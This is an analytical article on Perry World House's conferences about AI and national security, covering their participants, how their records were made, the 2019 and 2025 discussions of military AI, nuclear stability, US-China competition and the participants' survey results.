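# Perry World House conferences on artificial intelligence and national security

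## The conferences, their participants and their rules

Perry World House is the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global policy. It runs research projects, hosts visiting fellows from government and diplomacy, and holds conferences where academics meet current and former officials. Several have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons and international security. The two main ones were the Global Order Colloquium of September 2019 and the annual security conference of October 2025. Each produced a written summary of the discussions, a survey of participants and a set of papers that participants signed.

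The centre opened in September 2016, according to Krueger's (2025) profile in the university's alumni magazine. Its director, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, studies how military technologies spread between countries. In 2013, on a fellowship at the Pentagon, he helped draft one of the Defense Department's first directives on autonomous weapons. He was the centre's associate director when it opened and became director in July 2020. From 2022 to 2024 he returned to the Pentagon as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, while the philosopher Michael Weisberg ran the centre. Horowitz helped write some of the policy that participants discuss at the AI meetings he convenes.

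Much of the centre's work on AI belongs to its Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project, which Horowitz leads. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project*, the researchers study what makes the public and security officials willing to adopt new technologies, how those technologies affect deterrence, whether rival states can lower the risk of accidental conflict, and how general-purpose technologies contribute to economic and military power. In December 2025 Perry World House (2025) announced an offshoot, a programme of monthly seminars and dinners for people from industry, academia and civil society. Perry World House's *Technology for America* justifies the programme by arguing that the United States needs a policy agenda to keep its technological lead over China, so the centre is advocating a position on this subject as well as hosting discussions.

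### Terms

An autonomous weapon system, once a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system gives commanders analysis or recommendations but does not itself use force. The distinction is less clear in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander who approves every target on a software-generated list is formally in charge but may be deciding very little.

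To describe the human's role in the use of force, the Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment", while many critics of autonomous weapons prefer "meaningful human control". According to the report on the 2025 conference, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck, 2025), the Pentagon's reason is that militaries have no standard of "control" for weapons without AI.

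The same report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a model that matches or outperforms human experts across a broad range of tasks and can improve itself. The self-improvement condition makes this stricter than definitions that require only human-level performance. Diffusion means the spread of existing AI through an economy, government or military, as distinct from building more advanced models. Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a hotline or a shared testing standard, that rivals take to make accidental conflict less likely.

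### Meetings on AI and security

The Global Order Colloquium is the centre's conference series on world politics. Perry World House's *Past Global Order Workshops and Colloquia* covers the series and its smaller workshops from October 2016 to April 2023, and other notices and programmes fill in later years. The meetings closest to AI and security are these:

- March 2017: a policy workshop, "Emerging Technologies and Global Politics", for scholars of international law and of technology.
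- 23–24 September 2019: the Global Order Colloquium on AI, robotics and other emerging technologies. The funders, according to Perry World House's *How Emerging Technologies Are Rewiring the Global Order* (2019), were Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Elliott and Harriet Goldstein Private Foundation with Jesse Friedlander, and the Penn alumni Paritosh Thakore and Hemal Mirani. Besides the report, the meeting produced short signed papers, or thought pieces, and a set of articles in the *Texas National Security Review*.
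- 29 October 2019: a workshop on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, with Microsoft and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie foundation that funds the conferences. The Endowment published the resulting paper.
- 21–22 November 2019: a workshop on how new technologies strengthen autocracies and what democracies can do about it. Claire Finkelstein, a Penn law professor, convened it.
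- 4 April 2025: the Penn AI Governance Workshop, free to anyone at the university. The partners were two AI programmes at the Wharton School, the engineering school and the law school's Center for Technology, Innovation & Competition.
- 6–7 October 2025: the annual security conference, on AI governance and international politics, with two keynotes, a research roundtable and four panels. Carnegie Corporation again paid part of the cost, and Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, the web page for the report, also credits the Schlein Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Initiative Fund. The output was a report with a survey appendix and eleven thought pieces.
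- 13 February 2026: a side event at the Munich Security Conference on drones and precision warfare. Perry World House (2026) counted more than 20 guests, among them senior officers from Europe and Latin America.
- 8–9 October 2026: a conference on weaponized AI and robotics, which Penn's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law organised with Perry World House, the robot maker Ghost Robotics and the university's international office, Penn Global.

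Henry and Shattuck also count the Democracy and Emergent Technology series as a forerunner of the 2025 conference, but don't give its dates. The centre ran the series with Penn's Andrea Mitchell Center for the Study of Democracy.

The colloquia of other years had other main subjects. The 2017 colloquium dealt with populism, nationalism and the retreat from alliances, although its title included the word "technology". The 2018 colloquium was titled "Competing Visions of the Global Order", and later ones covered the United Nations at 75 (2020), forecasting (2021) and globalization (2022). Perry World House's *Global Shifts* describes a separate strand of the centre's work on cities, migration and climate change.

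The meetings varied in how much weight they gave security. Judging by the programme in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Penn AI Governance Workshop*, the April 2025 workshop was mostly about AI in society, oversight, regulation and teaching. Defence came up in the keynote by Radha Plumb, a former chief digital and AI officer of the Defense Department. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she separated the "mission of warfighting", meaning uses specific to armed forces, from the "business of warfighting", such as logistics and personnel, where the Pentagon faces much the same problems as a company or a university.

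The October 2026 conference had the narrowest military focus. *Ethical and Legal Frameworks for Weaponized AI and Robotics*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, sets out a programme of five closed workshops and one public panel. The workshops covered targeting decisions, decision-support systems that use large language models, harm to civilians, machine moral reasoning, and accountability from design to decommissioning. The first was to discuss the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update within 90 days. The workshops built on a conference that the Center held in spring 2024, and the draft papers are for a volume in an Oxford University Press series. The programme lists Ghost Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the rules for armed robots, as a host but gives no details of what the company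 contributed.

### Who took part

Two of the four expert panels in 2019 bore directly on national security. Horowitz moderated the panel on international security, which had six members:

- Missy Cummings, an engineer who directed Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory
- Erik Lin-Greenberg, then at Perry World House
- Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory
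- Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington
- Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and by then a visiting fellow at Perry World House
- Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University

The panel on global governance had four, with Amy Gadsden of Penn as moderator:

- Jason Matheny, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology
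- Elina Noor of the Institute of Strategic and International Studies in Malaysia
- Amandeep Singh Gill, an ambassador then at the Graduate Institute in Geneva
- Shawn Steene of the US Department of Defense

The remaining panels dealt with the state of the technology and with human rights, and the human rights panel included many law professors. Perry World House's *Fall 2019 Colloquium* also mentions a participant from Google who worked in public policy and one from WhatsApp who worked in communications. On the second day, journalists held public interviews with two former US cabinet members, John Kerry and Ash Carter; Raquel Urtasun, chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit; a former president of Kyrgyzstan; and two human rights advocates.

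Eight of the ten panellists on security and governance worked at American institutions. None of the panellists in the 2019 report came from a Chinese institution, although competition with China was among the subjects. The report's material on Chinese intentions is mostly a view from the United States. A year earlier, the centre's panel on shifts in power had included Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai, according to Perry World House's *Competing Visions of the Global Order* (2018).

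Less information is public about the 2025 conference. Perry World House (2025) identified seven people in a notice from the day after it. Gill, by then the UN's under-secretary-general and special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, gave one keynote by video in conversation with Horowitz, and Vijay Kumar, dean of Penn's engineering school, gave the other. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at Penn, spoke on the panel about chips and US-China competition, and Kevin Werbach, who teaches law and business ethics at Wharton, spoke about international cooperation. Plumb moderated the panel on military AI, and Robert Scher, an adviser to Perry World House, moderated the one on AGI. All of them except Gill had a post at Penn or at the centre.

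The thought pieces have twelve authors, according to the centre's announcement, which the British peace group Salisbury CND reposted as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025). Only one of them, Werbach, also appears in the notice. Another, Lauren Kahn, was Horowitz's research assistant as an undergraduate and, as Krueger reports, later went on assignment to the Pentagon office that Horowitz had led.

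Several people took part more than once, often in different roles. A dash in the table means only that the published line-ups list no role for that person, who may still have attended.

| Participant | September 2019 | April 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 (programme) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Governance panellist | – | Keynote speaker | – |
| Vijay Kumar | Panel moderator | – | Keynote speaker | – |
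| Michael Horowitz | Panel moderator | Co-organiser, moderator and panellist | Gill's interlocutor | Public panellist |
| Claire Finkelstein | Human rights panellist | – | – | Moderator of public panel |
| Christopher Yoo | Panel moderator | Moderator and panellist | – | – |
| Radha Plumb | – | Keynote speaker | Panel moderator | – |
| Kevin Werbach | – | Co-organiser, moderator and panellist | Speaker on cooperation | – |
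| Chris Callison-Burch | – | Panellist | Panellist | – |

Most of these are Penn faculty, who would be expected to attend Penn events. Gill is the exception. In 2019 he sat on a panel that debated whether existing international institutions could cope with AI, and he returned in 2025 as a senior official of the largest of those institutions.

### How the meetings became records

The first day of the 2019 colloquium was for invited experts and ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. Panellists submitted written analyses beforehand, and the centre asked the first day's participants to fill in an anonymous survey. The second day was open to the public, and the rule did not apply. Two Penn graduate students, Christine Carpenter and Casey Mahoney, wrote the report, and Christian Ruhl of the centre's staff wrote the closing recommendations.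 The centre had used much the same procedure in 2018. Natalia Henry, then a doctoral student at Penn, and Thomas Shattuck, then a programme manager at Perry World House, wrote the 2025 report.

The rule allowed Steene to discuss weapons policy in 2019 without anyone quoting him as the voice of the Pentagon. But it also removes information that a reader would want when judging an argument. Carpenter and Mahoney write, for example, that "several panelists" on the security panel thought it necessary to pursue military AI despite the risks. The panel had six members, including a former White House official, a researcher from an applied physics laboratory and a scholar who had written about the errors of AI systems. It matters a good deal which of them agreed, but the report gives neither names nor a count. Readers also can't tell whether two anonymous remarks on the same page come from one person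 or two.

The source of the quotations in the 2019 report is uncertain. According to a footnote, all direct quotations from the panels come from papers that panellists had submitted. This is plausible for the attributed quotations, but Carpenter and Mahoney also quote unnamed panellists responding to one another, and it is hard to see how those quotations could come from papers written in advance.

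Henry and Shattuck attribute nearly every view in the 2025 report to "participants", "panelists" or "experts". They mention that the panel on military AI "hotly debated" deterrence, but they give only the consensus and leave out the arguments against it. They also cite published work in footnotes, including articles that Horowitz co-wrote with Kahn and with Plumb in the months before the conference. A sentence with such a footnote may reflect what people said at the conference, what the organisers had already published, or both.

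Open sessions are easier to check, but their record also contains errors. In the 2019 public conversation on human rights, one speaker said, "This is an area where we have intuitions, but we have no laws." The colloquium report attributes the remark to Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, the former UN high commissioner for human rights, while the centre's web summary of the session attributes it to Kenneth Roth, then the head of Human Rights Watch.

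## What the discussions concluded in 2019 and 2025

Both conferences covered AI in war, competition between the United States and China, and the rules that governments might agree on. Many participants in 2019 doubted that the technology was good enough for war, while those in 2025 were more concerned with whether commanders, power grids and institutions could cope with it.

### Military use

Several participants in 2019 thought AI was less ready for use in war or medicine than its sellers or America's adversaries wanted people to believe. According to Perry World House's report on the colloquium, the main technical reason was that algorithms performed poorly when uncertainty was high. Missy Cummings wanted governments to have the expertise to spot exaggerated claims. Without it, states might believe their rivals' boasts, spend heavily on immature commercial products, and end up less secure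 with little new capability.

The security panel then asked what would happen if engineers overcame these limits. Paul Scharre compared AI with the machines of the industrial revolution, which took over physical labour. He argued that AI could take over much basic mental work in the armed forces, and that battle might then move too fast for human decisions. Many panellists expected the biggest effects in command and control, the system through which commanders receive information and give orders. Erik Lin-Greenberg saw a difficulty for alliances, whose members would have to share and combine more data. Rebecca Slayton pointed out that AI systems make errors and that enemies can deceive them. Faster decisions might also serve a military's aims less well. The panel disagreed about whether the overall effect would be "evolutionary" or "revolutionary".

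In 2025 the military panel treated AI as a collection of uses, from logistics software to autonomous weapons, each with its own risks. The concern about speed returned, now focused on crises, in which each side tries to show how far it is willing to go. Henry and Shattuck describe how automation could confuse that message. A rival might read an automated attack as a sign of overwhelming resolve. It might equally read it as a sign of weak resolve, because a state that sends machines risks fewer of its own troops.

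Participants also worried that automation bias would lead overloaded operators to approve everything. They proposed a confidence threshold, a standard of performance and risk that a system must meet before a military uses it for a given job. The standard for a lethal strike would differ from the one for sorting surveillance images, and the military would keep checking whether the system's performance had drifted since testing. Logistics and maintenance software could run with less supervision, provided it left an audit trail. Henry and Shattuck suggest no figures for these thresholds.

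A high threshold doesn't eliminate automation bias and may make it worse. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Michael Horowitz observes that people soon notice when an algorithm is no better than a coin flip, but find it much harder to challenge one that is right nine times out of ten. In experiments, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI trusted it too much, while people with more knowledge judged it more accurately. This supports another 2025 recommendation, that militaries train operators to question a system's output and design displays that make its uncertainty obvious.

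The third worry in 2025 was dependence on data centres. Participants thought it unlikely that a state would bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from developing AGI. They saw cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war as a more realistic danger, and expected data centres and power supplies to become targets once armies relied on them. They recommended spare data centres in several places, backups on allied territory, exercises in which the AI fails, and offline systems that people can run by hand. They also recommended that allies in NATO and similar groupings set up permanent joint testing of military AI, feeding it false signals and corrupted data to find its faults before an enemy did.

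The 2025 recommendations are less clear about the human's role. Henry and Shattuck explain why the Pentagon prefers "judgment" to "control", but then recommend control. They distinguish the two in one sentence, with human control for nuclear weapons and human judgment for all uses of force. However, the programme at the end of the report calls for "human control" of military AI in general. The difference matters in practice because an officer who launches a weapon that later picks its own target may have used good judgment about the launch and still have no control over the strike.

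The 2019 human rights panel discussed who is responsible when AI causes harm. One panellist said that the autonomy of a car or a missile doesn't break the chain of causation. Someone who lets a pet tiger loose can't blame the tiger, the panellist argued, and with AI "we have designed the tiger." Another preferred the comparison of several factories polluting one river, where each owes part of the damages. The panel leaned towards this second comparison, and some members favoured strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was.

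### Nuclear weapons

The consensus in 2025 was that AI would not cancel out second-strike capability. Henry and Shattuck give little of the reasoning, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes the physical obstacles. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. AI could help find them, for example by combining images from drones that follow mobile missile launchers. But the attacker must also send each location to a weapon, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. The attacker would have to succeed against every launcher in a large country while the defender tried to hide them.

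Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and communicate poorly through water, and tracking a fleet would take a very large number of sensors. Horowitz concedes that the risk would grow if AI and these related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

The article also shows why the conference's conclusion offers only limited reassurance. Horowitz mainly argues that the more a state trusts its second strike, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. A state that fears losing its weapons in a very fast war might plan to fire before incoming missiles land (launch on warning) or let lower-ranking commanders decide when to fire. Either choice makes an accidental war more likely, even if no attacker could have destroyed the weapons.

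Horowitz mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. On the Texas National Security Review podcast he notes, against his own argument, that Russia and China have feared an American first strike for decades, so perhaps only the United States is really confident. If so, his theory would still hold, but its implications would be much more worrying. He also acknowledges that many small uses of AI, each good but imperfect, might interact in ways that nobody can measure.

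Early warning illustrates the arguments on both sides. In 1983 a Soviet system wrongly signaled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted an AI system too much might not do the same, and developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks because there have been almost no real ones. But faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the balance to change as users move from overconfidence through distrust to a realistic view of what the system can do. He admits there isn't yet enough evidence to test this.

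The 2025 report recommends a ban on AI in nuclear systems but defines the ban in three ways. Henry and Shattuck first want nuclear systems to be "AI-free zones", then want AI kept out of nuclear command and control, and finally want it kept away from the authority to launch. Only the last version looks practical if Horowitz is right that some AI in early warning is inevitable. Nuclear command relies partly on sensors that conventional forces also use, and militaries are already adding AI to those sensors.

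### Competition with China

Some members of the 2019 security panel wanted to pursue military AI despite the risks, reasoning that states could not know their adversaries' intentions. One participant rejected the comparison with the space race and said of the US-China contest over basic AI technology, "Sometimes it's okay to be number two." The participant suggested that the advantage might go instead to whoever built the best organisations for people and machines to work in.

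A version of that argument became a main recommendation in 2025. Participants complained that the "AGI race" was ill-defined because its timelines and measures kept changing and nobody could explain what victory would look like. Several speakers thought that companies and investors had an interest in the rhetoric. The panel judged that the United States led in the most advanced models, computing power and investment, while China led in diffusion, with more public trust in AI, more widespread digital services and pressure from its leaders on ministries and industry to adopt it. In this view, the country that did best at diffusion would probably win.

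Participants discussed energy and chips because a lead in models depends on both. Data centres need electricity, water and suitable sites. Chip production relies on a narrow supply chain for lithography (the printing of circuits), critical minerals and advanced packaging. Export controls can slow a rival's access to chips but do not address these weaknesses, so participants wanted the United States to build more capacity with its allies. Henry and Shattuck also propose replacing talk of a race with things that governments can measure. Their first example, floating-point operations per second per month, is muddled because operations per second is already a rate.

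Unlike the speaker in 2019, the 2025 participants did not accept second place. They focused on competition in adopting AI, where they thought the United States was already behind. Their case also depends on the AGI panel's forecast that AGI would probably arrive gradually and reinforce the existing balance of power. If a model could improve itself, as the report's definition of AGI requires, a small lead at the frontier might grow quickly, and the wide use of older models might matter much less. The panel drew parallels with cyberwarfare and with earlier enthusiasm for networked forces, but neither of those technologies could improve itself.

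The emphasis on adoption also matches the research of the convener, Horowitz. He writes that technological leadership is "less than half the battle" for military power, a view he has defended since a 2010 book. The view may well be right, but the conference isn't strong independent evidence for it.

### Agreements between states

The governance panel in 2019 quickly agreed that international cooperation would help, and spent much of its time on how to achieve it. Panellists often brought up the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many objected that private companies do much of the work on AI. One panellist replied that rivals had cooperated before, sometimes informally, as when nuclear scientists met during the Cold War to discuss safety, but this didn't address the role of companies.

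Two panellists thought the whole debate was too general and wanted to discuss particular uses of AI. Elina Noor argued that Southeast Asia and other regions with little say in past agreements would have to take part. The report closed with modest recommendations for common technical standards, more experts in regulatory bodies, and investment in public goods such as digital medical records. The model for the standards was civil aviation, where airlines compete fiercely under shared rules. None of the recommendations dealt specifically with autonomous or nuclear weapons.

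John Kerry, the former secretary of state, was more ambitious in his public talk the next day. Asked about authoritarian governments' use of technology, he called for negotiations "on the same level as nuclear", with transparency and a means of enforcement. He also warned that an AI arms race could cost trillions of dollars. His confidence in such negotiations came from his experience of nuclear diplomacy, including the Iran deal, which the United States had left the year before.

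On the same day, Kenneth Roth and Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein argued against a treaty. Roth said negotiators weaken the text to keep everyone in the talks. He preferred strong standards that spread because other countries want access to the market, as with Europe's data protection law. He was talking about privacy, though, and armed forces have less reason to care about market access.

By 2025 participants had largely given up on a general treaty. Henry and Shattuck call one "nearly impossible" because the United States relies on markets and export controls, the European Union on precaution and regulation, and China on central direction. They recommend small agreements that the parties can test. Besides the nuclear ban, governments could promise not to attack AI infrastructure in peacetime and could limit the large-scale corruption of other countries' models. They could set up hotlines, agree on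 categories for reporting accidents and accept one another's test results. Panellists wanted military and civilian questions discussed together, although respondents to an earlier survey had split evenly on this.

A narrow promise can still be impossible to verify, and the nuclear ban is the clearest case. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review podcast that he has doubted for years whether such a ban could be verified, since no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear software. He puts more faith in leaders' wish to keep the final decision for themselves. In his article, Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Each side would share information about the systems it deploys, so that the other is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. He acknowledges that this information might also help a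 rival improve its own AI.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese statement in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers only to "AI". The channel resembled the hotlines that participants had recommended a year earlier, but it lacked the agreed list of incidents. According to Berkowitz, it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

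The November talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen produced an understanding on military AI that covers far more than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's account of the meeting. His fuller remarks, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), contain two different standards. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but the limit on autonomy applies only to "major military actions", which could leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It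 is much vaguer than the agreements recommended in 2025. So far, the talks between leaders that Kerry wanted have not produced the enforcement he also wanted.

### Companies and the Pentagon

Ash Carter's public talk was also about the role of private companies, which had troubled the governance panel in 2019. The former defence secretary said that major innovations now often pass from companies to the military, the reverse of the Cold War pattern, and that many people in Silicon Valley were reluctant to help. His advice to them was "If you think we'll make mistakes, get in the game." He had made the same case in an open letter that June to Google employees protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. He argued that if they refused, the work would go to others who might have less skill or weaker morals.

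Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had taken the first part of that advice and held a defence contract. *Tensions between Pentagon and Anthropic over AI red lines* (The World, 2026) cites unnamed officials and others who said that in February 2026 the Pentagon told the company to lift its restrictions on AI-controlled weapons and surveillance or risk losing the contract. Anthropic refused. According to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026), the government then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished it for criticism. A narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington.

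OpenAI's deal supports Carter's warning that someone else will do the work. But Anthropic's experience shows that agreeing to do the work doesn't settle who sets the limits. Anthropic was trying to restrict the government, whereas the 2025 participants had expected governments to put pressure on companies. Henry and Shattuck suggest that governments use their contracts to require companies to supply systems that people can explain and audit.

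Horowitz thought the dispute had more to do with distrust and personalities than with policy. In comments collected in Perry World House's *PWH Faculty Director Michael C. Horowitz In the News* (2026), he said that autonomous weapons would need more specialised algorithms than Claude's, and that Anthropic was willing to help make language models capable of powering such weapons. On that reading, the dispute was mostly about hypothetical future uses. The court didn't decide which of those uses a company may forbid. The Pentagon remains free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

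## What participants answered in the surveys

The survey results from the two conferences show how many participants held each view, which the summaries of the discussions almost never do. But both groups surveyed were small, and the published results contain mistakes.

### The 2019 survey

Twenty-two people from law and ethics, engineering and the social sciences answered the online survey that Perry World House ran for the 2019 colloquium. The centre doesn't say how many people it invited, so the response rate is unknown. It calls the survey "pre-colloquium", but it accepted answers from 16 August to 14 October, almost three weeks after the meeting, so some people may have answered after hearing the discussions. The web page that announced the results, Perry World House's *2019 Global Order Colloquium Report* (2020), more accurately calls it an "exclusive survey of workshop participants".

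With 22 respondents, the percentages convert easily into numbers of people:

| View | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to affect the global order significantly within 25 years | 82% | 18 |
| The global order has grown weaker over the past five years | 86% | 19 |
| China is likely to overtake the United States in AI research and development within 15 years | Over two-thirds | Probably 16 |
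| AI creates more potential for competition than for cooperation | 86% | 19 |
| AI is likelier to enable human rights abuses than to promote freedom and expression | 82% | 18 |

The questions on competition and on human rights seem to have offered only two answers each, so a respondent who thought AI would do a little more harm than good to human rights counted the same as one who expected a disaster. On another question, 27% agreed and 27% disagreed that governments were more likely than companies to use AI maliciously. The largest group, about ten people, took neither side, although Perry World House describes opinion as evenly split.

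The centre also asked participants to set an "AI Doomsday Clock", based on the clock that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and up to 2019 the *Bulletin* had never set its clock earlier than 17 minutes to midnight. On average, participants set the AI clock to about 2:45 in the afternoon. Perry World House took this to mean that an AI apocalypse was "a long way off".

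That reading is doubtful because the *Bulletin*'s clock expresses a level of danger, and an hour on it doesn't correspond to any number of years. The participants also had no common scale, and some of them were answering other questions. One chose 06:00 because dirty bombs were a bigger worry. Another chose noon because the danger lay in the struggle for power, and a third chose 21:00 because AI would cause no catastrophe but the perception of it might. Some respondents were also more alarmed than the average suggests. One chose 22:45, citing fast-growing capabilities, little regulation and a high potential for accidents, and another chose 23:58 because the great powers had no consensus on how to avert disaster.

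### Contradictions in the 2019 report

In the report's introduction, Perry World House writes that most participants considered transparency, safety and regulation a more pressing concern for states than a competitive edge. But in the accompanying chart, 55% appear to have chosen the competitive edge and 45% transparency, safety and regulation, which would be 12 people and 10 people respectively. Citing the survey as evidence that experts put safety first may therefore reverse the result.

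The question was also ambiguous, because "the more pressing concern for states" could mean what states should worry about or what they do worry about. A participant who wanted more regulation could have chosen the competitive edge to describe how governments behave.

The other contradiction is about an arms race over military uses of AI. The introduction says "nearly 88 percent" of participants thought one somewhat or very likely within 15 years, but neither of the two charts that could show this result matches. The likely answers add up to 95% in one chart and about 73% in the other. The 73% chart is probably about China overtaking the United States, since it fits the statement that over two-thirds expected this. The other chart would then be about the arms race. Its 95% would be 19 people out of 20 if two skipped the question.

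Nearly 88% doesn't match any whole number of people out of 20 or 22. It does match 14 out of 16, so the sentence may come from a draft written before all the answers had arrived, but this is a guess. Whichever figure is right, a large majority expected an arms race.

### The 2025 survey

Henry and Shattuck present the 2025 survey as eight charts in an appendix, without commentary. They warn that not everyone answered every question, but do not give the survey's dates or the number of respondents. Their main text indicates which answer was ahead for only one result in the table below, the American lead in frontier (most advanced) models. The table therefore lists the shares from largest to smallest and identifies the leading answer only in the first row.

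| Question | Possible answers | Shares, largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Which country's companies are ahead in building frontier models? | United States; other | 87.5% (United States); 2.5% |
| How likely is a country to field a new lethal autonomous weapon, "acknowledged as such", within five years? | Probable; improbable | 77%; 23% |
| Will major militaries use AI decision-support tools for most of their operational planning by 2030? | Yes; no | 56%; 44% |
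| Should international talks on the safety of non-military AI be combined with talks on military AI? | Yes; no | 50%; 50% |
| How long will it take a company to develop something "widely recognized" as AGI? | 2–3 years; 4–5 years; never | 56%; 37.5%; third figure missing |
| Which country will develop AGI first? | United States; China; other | 57%; 36%; 7% |

The figures in the first row don't add up to 100. The 2.5% is probably a misprint for 12.5%.

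Participants also answered two questions about AI adoption. One was whether the United States or China was ahead in using AI in the civilian economy, civilian government and national security agencies. The other was whether the US military was adopting AI too slowly or too quickly for office work, intelligence and surveillance, and battlefield use. The charts for these questions have scales but no printed values.

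Judging by the percentages, roughly 13 to 16 people answered each question. A split of 77% to 23% fits 10 people against 3, the shares for the first country to develop AGI fit 8, 5 and 1, and a split of 56% to 44% fits 9 against 7. Twice as many people would produce the same percentages, but the scale on the chart about the United States and China stops at eight. If the scale counts people, no more than 16 can have answered that question.

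The scale also suggests that participants disagreed about China. If at least 13 people answered, the majority in each area can't have been larger than eight to five. According to the report, participants later judged China to be ahead in diffusion, with no sign of so much disagreement. People may have changed their minds in the discussion, or Henry and Shattuck may have recorded the view of the most persuasive speakers.

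The wording also affects the results. A government could deploy an autonomous weapon and call it something else, so answers to the weapons question partly reflect how candid participants expected governments to be. The planning question doesn't specify whether "a majority" of planning means most plans or most of the work on each plan.

### What such small groups can show

One respondent accounts for about 4.5 percentage points in a group of 22 and more than six in a group of 16. If one respondent in 2019 had switched sides on competitive edge versus safety, the result would have been a tie. One switch would also have tied the 2025 result on decision-support systems, assuming 16 people answered.

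Neither survey used a random sample of experts. Perry World House chose the guests, most of the 2019 security and governance panellists worked at American institutions, and some guests may have ignored the survey. The percentages therefore describe only the people who answered, not experts in general. Even a random sample of 22 would leave wide margins. If 18 of the 22 gave an answer, the share among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%, and if 12 did, from about a third to three quarters.

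A larger survey shows how much results can depend on who is asked. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mainly from members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected the ability to build frontier models to remain concentrated in a few hands, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. A conference with older guests might have produced the opposite majority. Perry World House published no breakdown by age, and one based on 22 people would have meant little.

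Brandt and Segal's respondents were also pessimistic about cooperation. More than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to fall in the lower half of the scale for coherence. This makes it less likely that the pessimism of 2019 was specific to the people invited then. However, 84% of those who gave their location were in North America, so the two groups had much in common.

In the 2019 Perry World House survey, most respondents expected China to overtake the United States in AI research within 15 years. In the 2025 survey, most thought American companies were ahead in frontier models. Both groups could be right, since the 15 years run until 2034 and frontier models are only one part of AI research. The two surveys can't show a trend because they have no published questions in common. None of the published 2019 questions mentioned AGI.

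Measuring a change of opinion requires asking the same people the same question again. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' answers changed by less than a point, a shift that neither Perry World House survey could have detected.

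### The AGI answers and later forecasts

The AGI result is uncertain because it is unclear which share of respondents answered "never". Depending on which share that was, 44% (seven out of 16), 62.5% or about 94% of respondents expected AGI within five years, by about October 2030.

The percentages suggest that 14 people answered the question about which country would develop AGI first. It would be odd for so many to name a country if nine of the 16 respondents had answered "never" to the question about timing. This favours a smaller share for "never", but only weakly, because people can name the country most likely to develop AGI first even if they don't expect any country to develop it. However the shares are matched to the answers, at most 57% thought the United States would be first, while 87.5% thought its companies were ahead in frontier models. Some respondents evidently didn't expect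 that lead to decide which country would develop AGI first.

Late-2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, were at or before the early end of the participants' range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They used the term to mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

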